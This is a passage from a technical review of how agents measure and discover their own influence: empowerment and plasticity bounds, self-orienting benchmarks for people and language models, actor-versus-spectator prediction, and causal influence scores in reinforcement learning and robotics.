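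Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity limit each other. Take the actions in one stretch of time and the observations in another. The agent's empowerment from those actions to those observations, plus its plasticity from those observations to those actions, cannot exceed m, the most information that either stretch could carry. For n steps in each stretch, this gives:

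empowerment + plasticity ≤ m = n × log₂ (number of possible actions or observations, whichever is smaller)

The proof starts from the conservation law, by which the two quantities add up to the information that the actions and observations share, given the past. Two sequences cannot share more information than either contains, and a sequence of n left-or-right moves contains at most n bits, so the total cannot exceed n bits. The paper's formula counts the steps from a to b as b − a, which is one too few. It would set a limit of 9 bits for the ten-step corridor, where the pusher reaches 10.

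Some agents reach the limit with one quantity, which forces the other to zero. The pusher reaches it with 10 bits of empowerment. The follower copies random observations, like an agent that Abel and colleagues use. Its moves in steps 2 to 10 contain 9 bits, all of which come from the block's moves in steps 1 to 9, so none of the 9 bits can be influence.

The main illustration is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and a coin flip sets the light. The lever works more often in each successive room, and in the last room a pull always changes the light. As the mouse gains control, it therefore receives less information from the environment. If the coin's bias drifted over time, a mouse that stayed in the last room and controlled its light would never find out. The first room gives the mouse more to respond to, but if the mouse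 ignored the light, its plasticity would be zero there as well.

The theorem limits capacity, but an agent can still have a good deal of both empowerment and plasticity. The turn-taker gets 5 bits of one and 4 of the other by alternating, and Abel and colleagues expect agents to move between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment. A richer set of signals also allows more of both. Suppose a bell rings at random, and the pusher can raise a flag as well, which it does whenever the bell rang in the previous step. With four possible actions and four possible observations, the limit over ten steps rises to 20 bits, and the agent has 10 bits of empowerment and 9 of plasticity at the same time.

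Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero, but they leave the full conceptual analysis for later. By this criterion, the turn-taker in the corridor would be an agent. The pusher would not, because it lacks plasticity, and neither would the follower, because it lacks empowerment. The regulator would qualify only if we take the maximum over policies.

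### Training an agent for plasticity

Abel and colleagues suggest that designers should balance the two quantities, which requires ways to optimise both. Methods for increasing empowerment have existed for years. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, supply a first method for plasticity. A Bellman equation gives the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, and a program can solve it by repeatedly updating its estimates. Theirs is:

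V(s, a) = max E[ log( π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a) ) + γ V(s′, a′) ]

Here s and a are the previous state and action, and s′ and a′ are the next ones. E is the average over possible outcomes, and the maximum is over policies. The policy π gives the probability of the next action after the agent sees the new state, while q gives its probability before the agent sees it. The reward is high when the new state determines an action that was unpredictable without it. The discount factor γ, 0.9 in the experiments, makes later rewards count for less.

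Lucas and Precup prove that repeated updates converge to a single solution and that a deterministic policy can always achieve it. The program still has to choose actions for all possible next states together, because they share the same q. With four actions and ten possible next states, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million. To reduce the work, their algorithm discards a partial combination whenever another leads to the same q with a higher value.

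They tested the method in three small worlds:

- **Two states and two actions:** The agent has control in one state but not in the other. Training converged to about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and zero empowerment.
- **A road with five lanes:** The agent steers left, right or straight, and a random wind pushes it left, right or not at all. The least valuable choice was to steer off the edge from an outer lane. The agent then stays in that lane whatever the wind does, so its next position tells it nothing new.
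- **A grid world of 5 × 7 cells:** The agent chooses between two rooms. In one, every action takes it to a random cell of the room. In the other, it can move wherever it wants. The trained agent headed for the random room.

Empowerment is zero in the first world because the policy is deterministic, so the agent's actions add nothing to the history. In the grid world, the agent also gave up its influence more literally, because an agent trained only for plasticity seeks out places where it can only respond. No action in the random room affects where the agent lands, so forcing a different move there would make no difference, whereas in the other room it would change the agent's next cell.

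The equation only approximates the directed information because it covers one previous step rather than the whole history. Lucas and Precup found that policies with the same value under their equation could differ in total plasticity. The algorithm also requires the probabilities of all transitions in advance and stores a separate value for each state-action pair. Lucas and Precup leave to future work a version that learns from experience and one that balances plasticity against empowerment and reward.

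## Can an agent find out for itself what it controls?

The experimenter in the corridor experiment knows which moving part is the agent, and can force its moves or rewind the world. The agent has only its own actions and observations. But unlike someone who merely watches, it chooses the actions. If it flips a coin to choose each move, it is running the same randomised experiment that distinguished the pusher from the forecaster.

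Video game players face a version of this problem when several identical figures appear on the screen and they control only one. They usually find it by pressing a button and seeing which figure moves.

### How fast the evidence grows

Suppose an open grid contains two identical figures. One moves up, down, left or right as the agent commands. The other is a decoy that moves in a random direction at every step. At first, the agent considers each figure equally likely to be its own. It presses "up". Its own figure goes up, and the decoy also goes up one time in four. Three times out of four, then, only the agent's figure goes up, and the agent can identify it immediately. Otherwise both go up, the odds stay even, and the agent has to try again. On average it needs 1.33 moves.

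The chance that a decoy matches every command for k moves is (1/4)ᵏ. With more decoys, the agent has to wait until the last of them has made a wrong move:

| Moves | Chance that a single decoy still matches | Chance that at least one of ten decoys still matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 94% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 48% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Once these chances are small, each further move divides them by about four, so the agent needs only about one extra move when the crowd is four times as large.

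Unreliable controls slow this down, but not by much. Suppose the agent's figure moves as commanded nine times in ten and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions at random. A single mismatch then no longer rules a figure out. If one figure moves as commanded and the other doesn't, the odds that the first is the agent's are (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.25 × 0.033), or 27 to 1. A second step with the same result raises them to 729 to 1. Steps on which both figures move as commanded, or neither does, don't change the odds.

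It matters more whether the agent knows what its buttons do. If the four buttons could correspond to the four directions in any order, the agent can't learn which figure it controls from the first press, because any move by either figure fits some assignment of buttons to directions. The agent should then press the same button again. Its own figure must repeat its move, which the decoy does only one time in four. Pressing a different button is a weaker test, because the agent's figure must then move in a new direction, which the decoy does three times in four.

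But repetition can also mislead the agent. A decoy that always goes right would pass the test for as long as the agent kept pressing one button. And if the agent and a decoy both respond to the same light, the decoy's moves will match the agent's actions until the agent stops following the light. An agent that doesn't know what kind of decoy it faces does best to mix repeated presses with random ones.

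### Self-finding games

De Freitas and colleagues built several simple video games around this problem in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023). To play well, players had to work out which of several candidates they were. The 124 human players performed nearly as well as possible. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train neural networks by trial and error to collect reward, did far worse, even though they learn much more complicated video games.

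One likely reason is that such an algorithm normally learns a single policy over many rounds. If the agent controls the left-hand figure in every round, the policy can come to depend on that without representing which figure is the agent. When the agent controls a different figure in a new round, it has to learn again, whereas a person finds out which figure they control in a move or two and carries on as before. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that this ability to find out lets people adapt so easily to new settings.

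Language models can do better. In 2025, *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* described a grid world in which a model had to reach a goal without knowing which entity it controlled. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified its entity efficiently and came close to the best possible performance. The reasoning model o4-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, could not identify its entity, but o3, another reasoning model, could. The paper credits o3's success to more advanced training, such as learning to backtrack from mistakes, but that is hard to establish from three models. As its name suggests, o4-mini is also a small model, so size could explain the difference just as well.

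Newer models have faced a broader problem in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that Chollet (2026) designed to test how efficiently a system copes with unfamiliar tasks. The games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. At their launch in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the best AI systems scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026), the organisation that runs the test. A player has to discover both what each action does and what counts as winning, so a low score is not evidence that a model failed to identify what it controls.

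Later analyses suggest that models struggle more with working out a game's rules than with finding what they control. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the most common failure was that a model saw correctly what an action did to an object but drew the wrong conclusions about how the game worked. For example, it might notice that a button rotated a piece without realising that the rotation decided which side would receive a new value. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes notes that the model kept in its own shorthand, recording where the player stood, which way it faced, whether it was carrying anything, and which spot on the screen worked which mechanism. A model that keeps such notes has identified the figure it controls, at least in that game.

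### Mirrors

Animal researchers have long used mirrors to study self-recognition. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea for eight vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each model steered a body through a simulated room and saw from that body's point of view. It had to go to the cube that matched its body's colour, but it couldn't see its own colour directly. The room usually had a mirror, but nothing identified it as one.

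The researchers then varied the room. They took the mirror away, gave the model a false statement about its colour, added between one and six other agents, or partly hid the reflection behind clutter. In the cluttered room, the model only had to name its colour. The table gives the share of correct final answers for five of the models:

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement | Other agents | Clutter |
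|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 52% | 14% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 14% | 43% | 67% | 14% |
| GPT 5.1 | 52% | 19% | 52% | 38% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 38% | 71% | 19% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10% | 0% | 24% | 33% | 0% |

The room without a mirror is the baseline for interpreting the other columns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the best score with a mirror, but it also chose the right cube about half the time with no way of seeing its colour. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts or guessing. Qwen 3.6 Plus is better evidence that a model can use its reflection, because its score falls from 71% to 14% without the mirror.

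The models rarely failed for lack of looking in the mirror. Ministral looked in 86% of the trials with a plain mirror and correctly named its own colour at some point in 67%, but it ended at the right cube in only 10%. The false statement affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most. It looked in the mirror every time and still chose the wrong cube in six out of seven trials.

Only the room with other agents resembles the problem of the decoys, because a model there has to work out which of several reflections moves when it does. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in that room, at 71%, but the score is weaker evidence of self-finding than it looks. Other agents could have the same colour as the model, in which case the wrong reflection would lead to the right cube. A model might also recognise its reflection from the geometry of the mirror, without making any test movements. The scores and their margins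 of error fit only 21 trials per model in each room, so Gemini's odd improvement when other agents were present, from 43% to 71%, is a difference of six trials.

### Predicting with and without the action

If an agent's observations contain figures, it can look for one that moves according to its actions. A more general method is to compare two predictors of the next observation, one that takes the agent's action as an input and one that doesn't. If including the action improves the prediction, the action may have influenced what happened. Ye's agency gain is a comparison of this kind.

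The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes judging whether a sensation came from one's own action or from some other cause as a form of causal inference, and traces an early insight into it to Hermann von Helmholtz. He asked why the world doesn't seem to move when we move our eyes. He answered that the brain uses the command to the eye muscles to predict how the image on the retina will shift, and cancels that shift before we become aware of it.

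Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, call the predictor that uses the agent's action the "actor model" and the one that doesn't the "spectator model". A driver needs an actor model because turning the wheel changes where the car goes. A passenger's hands don't steer the car, so the passenger can predict its path better by ignoring them and watching the driver's, as in a spectator model.

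In the corridor, the two models would predict the block's next move with the following success:

| Agent | Actor model | Spectator model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Follower | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Forecaster, light visible to both models | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Forecaster, light visible to neither | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| The same forecaster, now moving by coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |

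The fourth row is a mistake, and the forecaster would make it about itself if neither of its models received the light. Ligneul and colleagues discuss almost the same case, in which a weather forecaster's statements share much information with the rain, but the forecaster doesn't control the weather. They solve this by measuring how much the action improves a prediction made from the previous state, which is the transfer entropy from actions to states. This is enough for the weather if the previous state includes the clouds and the air pressure. Otherwise, the forecaster's statements will still improve the prediction. An agent that can't be sure it has seen every common cause needs to act at random for a while, which is the remedy in the last row.

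### How people judge whether they have control

Ligneul and colleagues designed a game with three shapes and three coloured buttons to test whether people compare two such models. At each step the participant saw a shape and pressed a button, and another shape appeared. Under some rules the next shape depended on the button, while under others it depended on the previous shape and the buttons had no effect. The rules held most of the time, but not always, and they changed without warning.

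Every so often, the researchers asked participants for two predictions, such as what would follow a circle if they pressed the blue button and what would follow it if they pressed the yellow one. Different answers meant the participant thought the buttons mattered, and identical answers suggested the participant thought they did not. There were no rewards, so nobody could confuse control with doing well.

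The design also separates control from predictability. Suppose, to simplify, that the rules never fail and the participant presses buttons at random. When the button determines the next shape, that shape has a probability of 1 under the actor model and 1/3 under the spectator model. When the previous shape determines it, the probability is 1 under both models. Someone who knew the rule, the previous shape and the button pressed could predict the next shape equally well in both cases, but the action affects the shape only in the first.

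In the researchers' account of how people do this, each step provides a small piece of evidence:

evidence = P(next shape | shape, button) − P(next shape | shape)

The learner keeps a running average of this difference. It relies mainly on the actor model when the average is above a threshold, and mainly on the spectator model when it is below. Among 50 participants, this account correctly predicted 72.1% of the time whether someone's two answers would differ, compared with 66.5% for an account with only an actor model. The gap is modest, but the two-model account also did better in the other two groups of participants. Participants also slowed down after events that were unexpected under either model, and each kind of surprise had its own effect, which is consistent with the two-model account.

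People also used a shortcut. One of the two rules that gave them control let them make the same shape appear twice in a row, which no other rule allowed. They gave different answers in 82.3% of cases under that rule and 75.6% under the other rule that gave them control.

That rule also exposes a weakness of the method. A participant who liked circles could have kept the circle on the screen by pressing the right button every time. A circle would then always follow a circle, so the spectator model would predict as well as the actor model, and the evidence would be zero even though the participant had complete control. The regulator, which holds a block steady against the wind, would have the same difficulty discovering its own influence. To learn what they control, both would sometimes have to do something other than what they want.

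A further experiment tested whether stress distorts the judgement. Half of the 54 new participants could learn to avoid mild electric shocks by pressing the right one of six buttons. Each of the others received the same shocks as a partner in the first group, whatever they pressed. Both groups then played the game with the shapes. Those who could not avoid the shocks needed more evidence before they treated the buttons as effective, but their predictions were about as accurate as the other group's.

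Ligneul and colleagues conclude that uncontrollable stress lowers people's expectation of control in general, including over things unrelated to the stress. This is close to the original theory of learned helplessness, which Baratta and colleagues have since abandoned. But we can't tell from this comparison which view is right, because without a group that received no shocks, we don't know whether helplessness raised one group's threshold or success lowered the other's.

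### When the model has the wrong delay

An actor model has to link each observation to the action that caused it, which requires an assumption about how long actions take to have an effect. If that assumption is wrong, the comparison can give the opposite of the correct result.

Imagine a pusher that keeps pushing in one direction and reverses about once every 20 steps. Its push shifts the block by one cell, +1 or −1, and a random gust shifts it by another cell in either direction. The actor model predicts that the block will move with the push but knows nothing about the gust. The spectator model makes the best linear prediction it can from the block's last movement. If the effect of a push arrives later than the actor model assumes, the average squared errors are:

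| Error in the assumed delay | Actor model's error | Spectator model's error | Advantage of the actor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.60 | +0.60 |
| 1 step | 1.20 | 1.60 | +0.40 |
| 2 steps | 1.38 | 1.60 | +0.22 |
| 3 steps | 1.54 | 1.60 | +0.05 |
| 4 steps | 1.69 | 1.60 | −0.09 |

The gust contributes 1 to the actor model's error in every row. The rest comes from steps on which the pusher reversed between the push that moved the block and the push used as the cause in the model. With an error of four steps, the model that includes the action predicts worse than the one that doesn't. An agent relying on this comparison would conclude that something else moves the block, even though the agent's influence is the same in all five rows.

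*Agency emerges from asymmetric access to motor information in a minimal predictive framework* reports a reversal of this kind in simulation. It compares a predictor that receives the movement commands with one that doesn't, and finds a critical delay at which the attribution of agency collapses. It also finds that the two predictors have equal errors if both or neither receive the commands, which leaves no basis for attributing agency. This finding is less informative than it sounds, because the paper defines its agency index as the difference between the two errors.

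Acting at random protects an agent against hidden common causes, but it also makes the agent's timing assumptions more critical. If the pusher flipped a coin at every step, its last push would carry no information about the one before, and a timing error of a single step would reverse the verdict (3 for the actor model against 2 for the spectator).

The fix is to give the actor model several recent actions, along with everything the spectator model has, and let it learn which actions matter. With enough data, it should do no worse than the spectator, because it can learn to ignore the actions. It can still miss an effect whose delay is longer than the span of past actions it receives. In that case the difference between the two models' performance falls to zero instead of turning negative, and the agent wrongly concludes that it has no influence.

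### Contingency awareness in Atari games

Researchers working on game-playing agents have studied this problem as contingency awareness, a term from infant research for recognising that some events depend on one's own behaviour. In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues defined it exactly for Atari games. A pixel belongs to the contingent region if at least two of the available actions would give it different colours in the next observation. In some games, the region includes bullets and missiles as well as the area around the player's character, so it can have separate parts.

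They found these regions in two ways. In the more direct one, a program saved the state of a game, tried the possible actions from it and compared the resulting images, much like the branching runs in the corridor. It then trained a classifier to recognise contingent regions from the colours of nearby pixels. In the other, which needs no saved states, the program learned from ordinary play to predict which pixels would change colour after each action, and marked the pixels whose predictions differed enough between actions.

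Across 51 games, the classifier was right about 96.9% of pixels on average with saved states and 91.9% without. These figures overstate how well it works, because most of the screen usually doesn't depend on the action, so a classifier that marked nothing would also score well. Only 40% of the pixels marked by the version with saved states were contingent, and it found 57% of all contingent pixels. Bellemare and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's use of five-by-five-pixel blocks, which blurs the edges of a region but still locates it. In games where the player has a character on the screen, the classifier found the area around it. The researchers gave the estimated position to learning agents as an additional input, and concluded that contingency awareness is generally useful to such agents.

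Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the prediction by training a network to infer from two consecutive images which action the agent took between them. The network divides the screen into a 9 × 9 grid and learns how much weight to give each cell. Most of the weight goes to the player's character, because it usually reveals the action best. The researchers checked the character's estimated position against the game's memory in four games, and the estimate was typically one or two cells from the true position.

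The purpose was to help agents explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player earns no points until they pick up a key in the first room, and later rewards are also rare, so an agent has very little to learn from if it uses only its score. Choi and colleagues added a bonus of 1/√n for the n-th visit to a situation, which they defined by the character's position, the room and the points earned so far. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1, which encourages the agent to go to places it hasn't been.

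| Agent (100 million steps of training) | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13 | 574 | 0 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar images | 412 | 276 | 31 |
| Bonus using the estimated position | 6,635 | 5,316 | 204 |
| Bonus using the true position | 6,600 | 24,296 | 1,100 |

The jump from 13 to 6,635 reflects both the benefit of having any bonus and the benefit of knowing where the character is. The second row helps separate the two, because that agent also earned a novelty bonus but counted whole images, in which a moving enemy can make an old place look new. The estimated position was as useful as the true one in Montezuma's Revenge, but much less useful in the other two games. With a different learning algorithm and five times as much training, the method reached 11,618 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 29 for the same algorithm without the bonus.

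A network that guesses the action from the images can use anything correlated with the action, whether or not the action caused it. Comparing actions from a saved state avoids this problem. If an agent has learned to jump whenever a skull rolls towards it, the skull predicts the jump just as well as the character's movement does, so the network could give the skull some of the weight. In the forecaster's world, the block would reveal the forecaster's move perfectly, so the network might identify the block as the thing the forecaster controls.

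## How can influence be estimated from an agent's own experience?

Suppose the pusher flips a coin only for its first move and then alternates between left and right. The block still moves with it at every step. But after the first step, the block's last move is enough to predict its next one, so the pusher's actions add nothing more to the directed information. Someone who has only the record can't detect the influence, because a block that alternated by itself, next to an agent that alternated in time with it, would leave the same record. An experimenter could detect it by forcing the pusher to go left twice in a row and checking whether the block does too.

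Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) describe a similar case in *Quantifying causal influences*, where two variables strongly influence each other but the transfer entropy is zero. Directed information has the same problem, because it also conditions on the affected variable's entire past. To measure influence, they instead cut the causal link and feed the receiving end an independent value drawn with the cause's usual frequencies. The alternating pusher goes each way half the time, so with the link cut, the block would match the pusher's move with probability 0.5 instead of 1. This gives an influence of log₂(1 / 0.5), or one bit per step. But the calculation requires knowing how the block responds to each action in each situation, which the pusher's record doesn't show.

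### Overlap and exploration

Estimating an action's effect from a record requires overlap, also known as positivity. Every action we want to compare must have some chance of occurring in every situation we want to judge:

P(action | situation) > 0

The alternating pusher always goes right after going left, so its record never shows what happens when it goes left twice in a row, however long the record is.

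Random exploration restores overlap. If the pusher moves at random on one step in ten, half of those moves still fit the pattern, so it breaks the pattern on about one step in twenty. When it does, the block breaks the pattern too, whereas a block alternating by itself would continue it. The directed information rises from zero to 0.29 bits per step, which is still well below one bit because the measure depends on how often the pusher varies its moves as well as how strongly the block responds.

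Random exploration interferes with whatever the agent is trying to achieve. The regulator's block is normally off the mark in about one step out of 100, but this rises to about six out of 100 when the regulator makes random pulls at the same rate. A random turn of the wheel would do much more harm in a car on a motorway.

Random exploration is also slow. The corridor of 250 cells has 62,500 arrangements of agent and block. Seeing ten departures from the pattern in each one would take about 12.5 million steps, even if the agent visited them all equally often. In practice, we need a model that generalizes from some arrangements to others.

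A world model, a network that predicts what will follow each action, can be wrong about actions that are rare in its training data. Researchers often train these models on demonstrations by experts. Since experts nearly always take the right action, the network can predict the next image well while ignoring the action. When given an unusual command, it may still predict the expert's success.

In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) score a model by how much knowing the action reduces its prediction error, which is close to the comparison between actor and spectator models. They prove that, for a given set of situations and a given policy, this score can't exceed the true mutual information between the action and the next state, given the current state. For the alternating pusher, that limit is zero however large the network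 is.

The idea was tested in Four Rooms, a grid world small enough to check every combination of state and action. Across datasets of different kinds and sizes, the score had a 0.979 correlation with the model's accuracy in simulating the world. Random actions gave the best data when each run could start anywhere, but did much worse when every run started in the same place, so much of their benefit came from the variety of starting positions.

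Bateman and colleagues deliberately collected the missing data for a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Their method rewards the robot for reaching states that are rare in the existing data, and for taking actions that can be identified from their results. A model trained on 3,000 expert runs and 500 of the new runs predicted the position of the robot's tip as well as a model trained on 300,000 expert runs.

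The gain was much weaker for the block. In a harder test, where the robot pushed the block away from its usual goal, the model with the 500 new runs recovered about 20% of the block's pixels, compared with 28% for the model trained on 300,000 expert runs. A robot's influence on its own tip is easier to learn because the tip responds to almost every command.

### A score for each situation

A robot arm can move an object on a table only when the object is within reach. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure influence separately for each state s:

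C(s) = I(A; B′ | S = s)

Here A is the action and B′ is the object's next state. The score is calculated as if the agent chose its action uniformly at random, which is enough to detect any influence the agent could have. If two actions lead to different probabilities for the object's next state, every policy that gives both actions some chance will show a dependence between A and B′. So if a policy that tries every action shows no dependence, no other policy can have influence in that state.

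The score describes the situation, not the particular action taken. An arm that moves away from a nearby object still gets a positive score, because another action would have touched the object.

The score is also a lower bound on one-step empowerment, which uses the best distribution of actions instead of the uniform one. But the score applies to one chosen object, so the agent's control of its own arm doesn't count.

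The world can't be rewound, so a learned model supplies the branches:

1. Train a neural network on recorded steps to predict the object's next position from the current state and the action. Each prediction is a normal distribution with its own mean and variance.
2. For the state in question, draw K random actions, usually 64.
3. Use the network to predict the result of each action.
4. Average these predictions to get the forecast for someone who doesn't know the action.
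5. Calculate how far each prediction departs from the average forecast, and take the mean.

In symbols, the estimate is:

Ĉ(s) = (1/K) Σᵢ D( p(b′ | s, aᵢ) ‖ (1/K) Σₖ p(b′ | s, aₖ) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(p / q) over outcomes drawn from p. On the slippery floor, the score is 0.53 bits, the same as the mutual information for an agent that moves by coin flip. If the agent is too far away to touch the block, both predictions equal the average and the score is zero.

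The estimate can miss influence that only a few actions have. If one action in 100 would touch the object, a random sample of 64 actions includes none that would about 53% of the time. Seitzer and colleagues found that the number of samples made little difference overall, but they expected it to matter in such borderline cases.

The first test of the method was a sliding task where the correct answer is known. An agent and an object sit on a line, and the agent chooses its acceleration at each step. The agent can't cross the middle of the line, so it must hit the object at the right speed to make the object slide into a goal zone. The experimenters determine whether the agent has influence in a given state by simulating full acceleration in each direction and checking whether either leads to a collision that changes the object's motion.

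A second test used a simulated robot arm that picks up and moves an object. The labels for which states have influence are less certain in this test, because they come from a rule of thumb about how far the arm can reach in one step. The table compares four methods. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random state with influence than to a random state without it. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged states that have influence, averaged over different thresholds for flagging.

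| Method | Sliding task: AUC | Sliding task: average precision | Robot arm: AUC | Robot arm: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Uncertainty about the object's next position | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights of a Transformer network | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Actual contact, from the simulator | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

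Contact is a worse measure of influence than the influence score, even though it comes straight from the simulator, because it misses states where the agent could have touched the object but didn't. The influence score also missed some of these states. In one run, the arm briefly touched the object and then hovered nearby for several steps, and the score fell to almost zero while the object was still within reach.

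Seitzer and colleagues then used the score to speed up learning. The arm received a reward only for bringing the object to its goal, so early in training it had little to learn from. They tried three changes:

- **A bonus for influence:** the agent earned extra reward in states with a high score. It reached a 60% success rate four times as fast as without the bonus.
- **Better exploration:** when exploring, the agent took the action whose predicted result departed most from the average forecast. This roughly doubled the speed of learning.
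- **Better use of old data:** the agent relearned more often from runs in which it had more influence. It learned 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as with a common method that favours steps with large prediction errors.

All three together reached 95% success in 3,000 runs. With the bonus as its only reward, the agent learned within 2,000 runs to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. The score is therefore useful for training, but a less accurate score might also have helped by drawing the arm towards the object.

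The method requires a list of the objects in the world and a complete view of their states, which rules out hidden common causes. It also requires a good model, and in experiments neural networks sometimes failed to learn how actions affect objects.

### What came after the 2021 score

Later researchers calculated the score with better models and found new uses for it. Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues used it to create additional training data in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024). In *CAIMAN* (2025), Yuan, Cheng and colleagues used it as a reward bonus to teach a four-legged robot to push objects with its body.

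In the robot experiment, successful training depended on how the box's motion was modelled. Yuan and colleagues started with a simple rule that if the robot is close to the box and moving towards it, the box moves along the line between them. A network then learned to correct the rule for effects such as friction and collisions. When walls blocked the direct path to the target, training succeeded with the rule and the correction together, but failed with either the rule alone or a network trained from scratch. The trained policies also worked on a real robot with a 5.5-kilogram box, although a motion-capture system had to supply the positions.

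Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) use a different comparison in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They count one object as acting on another if the second would probably have moved differently had the first not been there. This covers influence between objects as well as the agent's own influence. In a simulated kitchen, their method was wrong in 7.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% for the best earlier method they tested. They didn't test the 2021 score in this comparison, so we can't tell from it which of the two methods detects influence better.

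### Other sources of error

Errors in a model can look like influence. Suppose an agent tries each of two actions ten times next to a block that moves randomly, regardless of what the agent does. The block happens to go right seven times after one action and four times after the other. The mutual information calculated from these frequencies is 0.07 bits, but the true value is zero. The error averages about 0.04 bits over many such 20-step experiments, and about a tenth of that with ten times as many steps.

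Influence estimated from a small sample is too high on average. The estimate subtracts the uncertainty given the action from the uncertainty without it. Small samples make both look too low, but they affect the uncertainty given the action more, since each action has only part of the data. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), a paper on teams of language-model agents, reports this bias in its own estimates. Neural networks can make a similar mistake, as in an example from *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where an overfitted network detects extra information that isn't there.

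Unfamiliar situations cause another kind of false alarm. A model trained only on rooms that contain a certain object may predict badly without that object in its input. The worse prediction then suggests that the object was having an effect. Chuck and colleagues reduce this problem by retraining the model on the cases their method creates.

Contact can also be so rare that most of an apparently good detector's alarms are false. In data from a robot arm moving at random, Seitzer and colleagues found that the arm had influence over the object in only 3.3% of steps, compared with 45.3% in data from an arm learning its task. If a detector found 90% of the steps with influence and gave false alarms on 5% of the others, 94% of its alarms would be correct on the learner's data but only 38% on the random data, because steps without influence are so much more common there. Similarly, a predictive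 model can achieve a low average error by always predicting that the object will stay where it is. Researchers often deal with this by giving the rare contacts more weight in training.

A score that measures influence only one step ahead misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent shoves a block, which slides for three steps and then rings a bell. When the agent shoves the block, no action can affect the bell in the next step. By the time the bell is about to ring, the agent can no longer stop the block. The one-step score for the bell is therefore zero throughout, even though the shove caused it to ring.

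Chuck and colleagues handle such cases by following chains of interactions, from the action to the block and from the block to the bell. But an error in any link makes the whole chain wrong. Their method was wrong in 11.3% of cases in a simulated air hockey game. If errors were independent at that rate, it would get a chain of three links right about 70% of the time and a chain of ten about 30%. In worlds with obstacles, they found that accepting only chains of up to three links was more stable.

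Over longer horizons, errors accumulate even without a chain of objects, because the model has to build each prediction on the one before. *VIScore* (2026) estimates influence over several steps by making small changes to an expert's sequence of actions and comparing the resulting spread of outcomes with the noise in the prediction. For a single variable, measured in bits, the formula reduces to:

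influence = ½ log₂(1 + variance due to the actions / variance of the noise)

If the actions produce a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, the influence is one bit. If the noise variance grows to 15 over a longer horizon, the same action variance gives only 0.13 bits. When that noise comes from the model rather than the world, the estimate falls even though the agent's influence hasn't changed. The method also considers only actions close to the expert's, so it can miss the effects of very different action sequences.

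With more variables, there are more links to test and more ways to confuse them. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests every pair of objects, or 30 directed links for six objects. In an artificial system of random linear relations, Chuck and colleagues had an error rate of 0.8% with one factor, 1.4% with two and 25.1% with six. The error rate also depends on more than the number of objects, since it was 7.4% in a world of six colliding shapes.

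Variables can also act jointly. The two fair coins together decide a third sequence, but neither coin alone gives any information about it. If the second coin instead comes up heads nine times in ten, the first coin alone gives 0.53 bits about the sequence, although the mechanism is the same. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) shows that, in general, whether such information is above zero depends on how the inputs vary as well as on how they act.

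### Estimates for language-model agents

Language-model agents browse websites and use software through text, so their worlds have too many possible observations to count. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates effective empowerment from records of such interactions. Effective empowerment is the average information that an action gives about a later state when the current state is known. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely.

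The method first turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get nearly identical lists. It then trains two scoring functions to pick out the observation that really came later from a batch that also contains observations from other runs. One function receives the current observation and the action, while the other receives only the current observation. The average difference between their scores is the estimate of influence, so this is another way to compare predictions made with and without the action.

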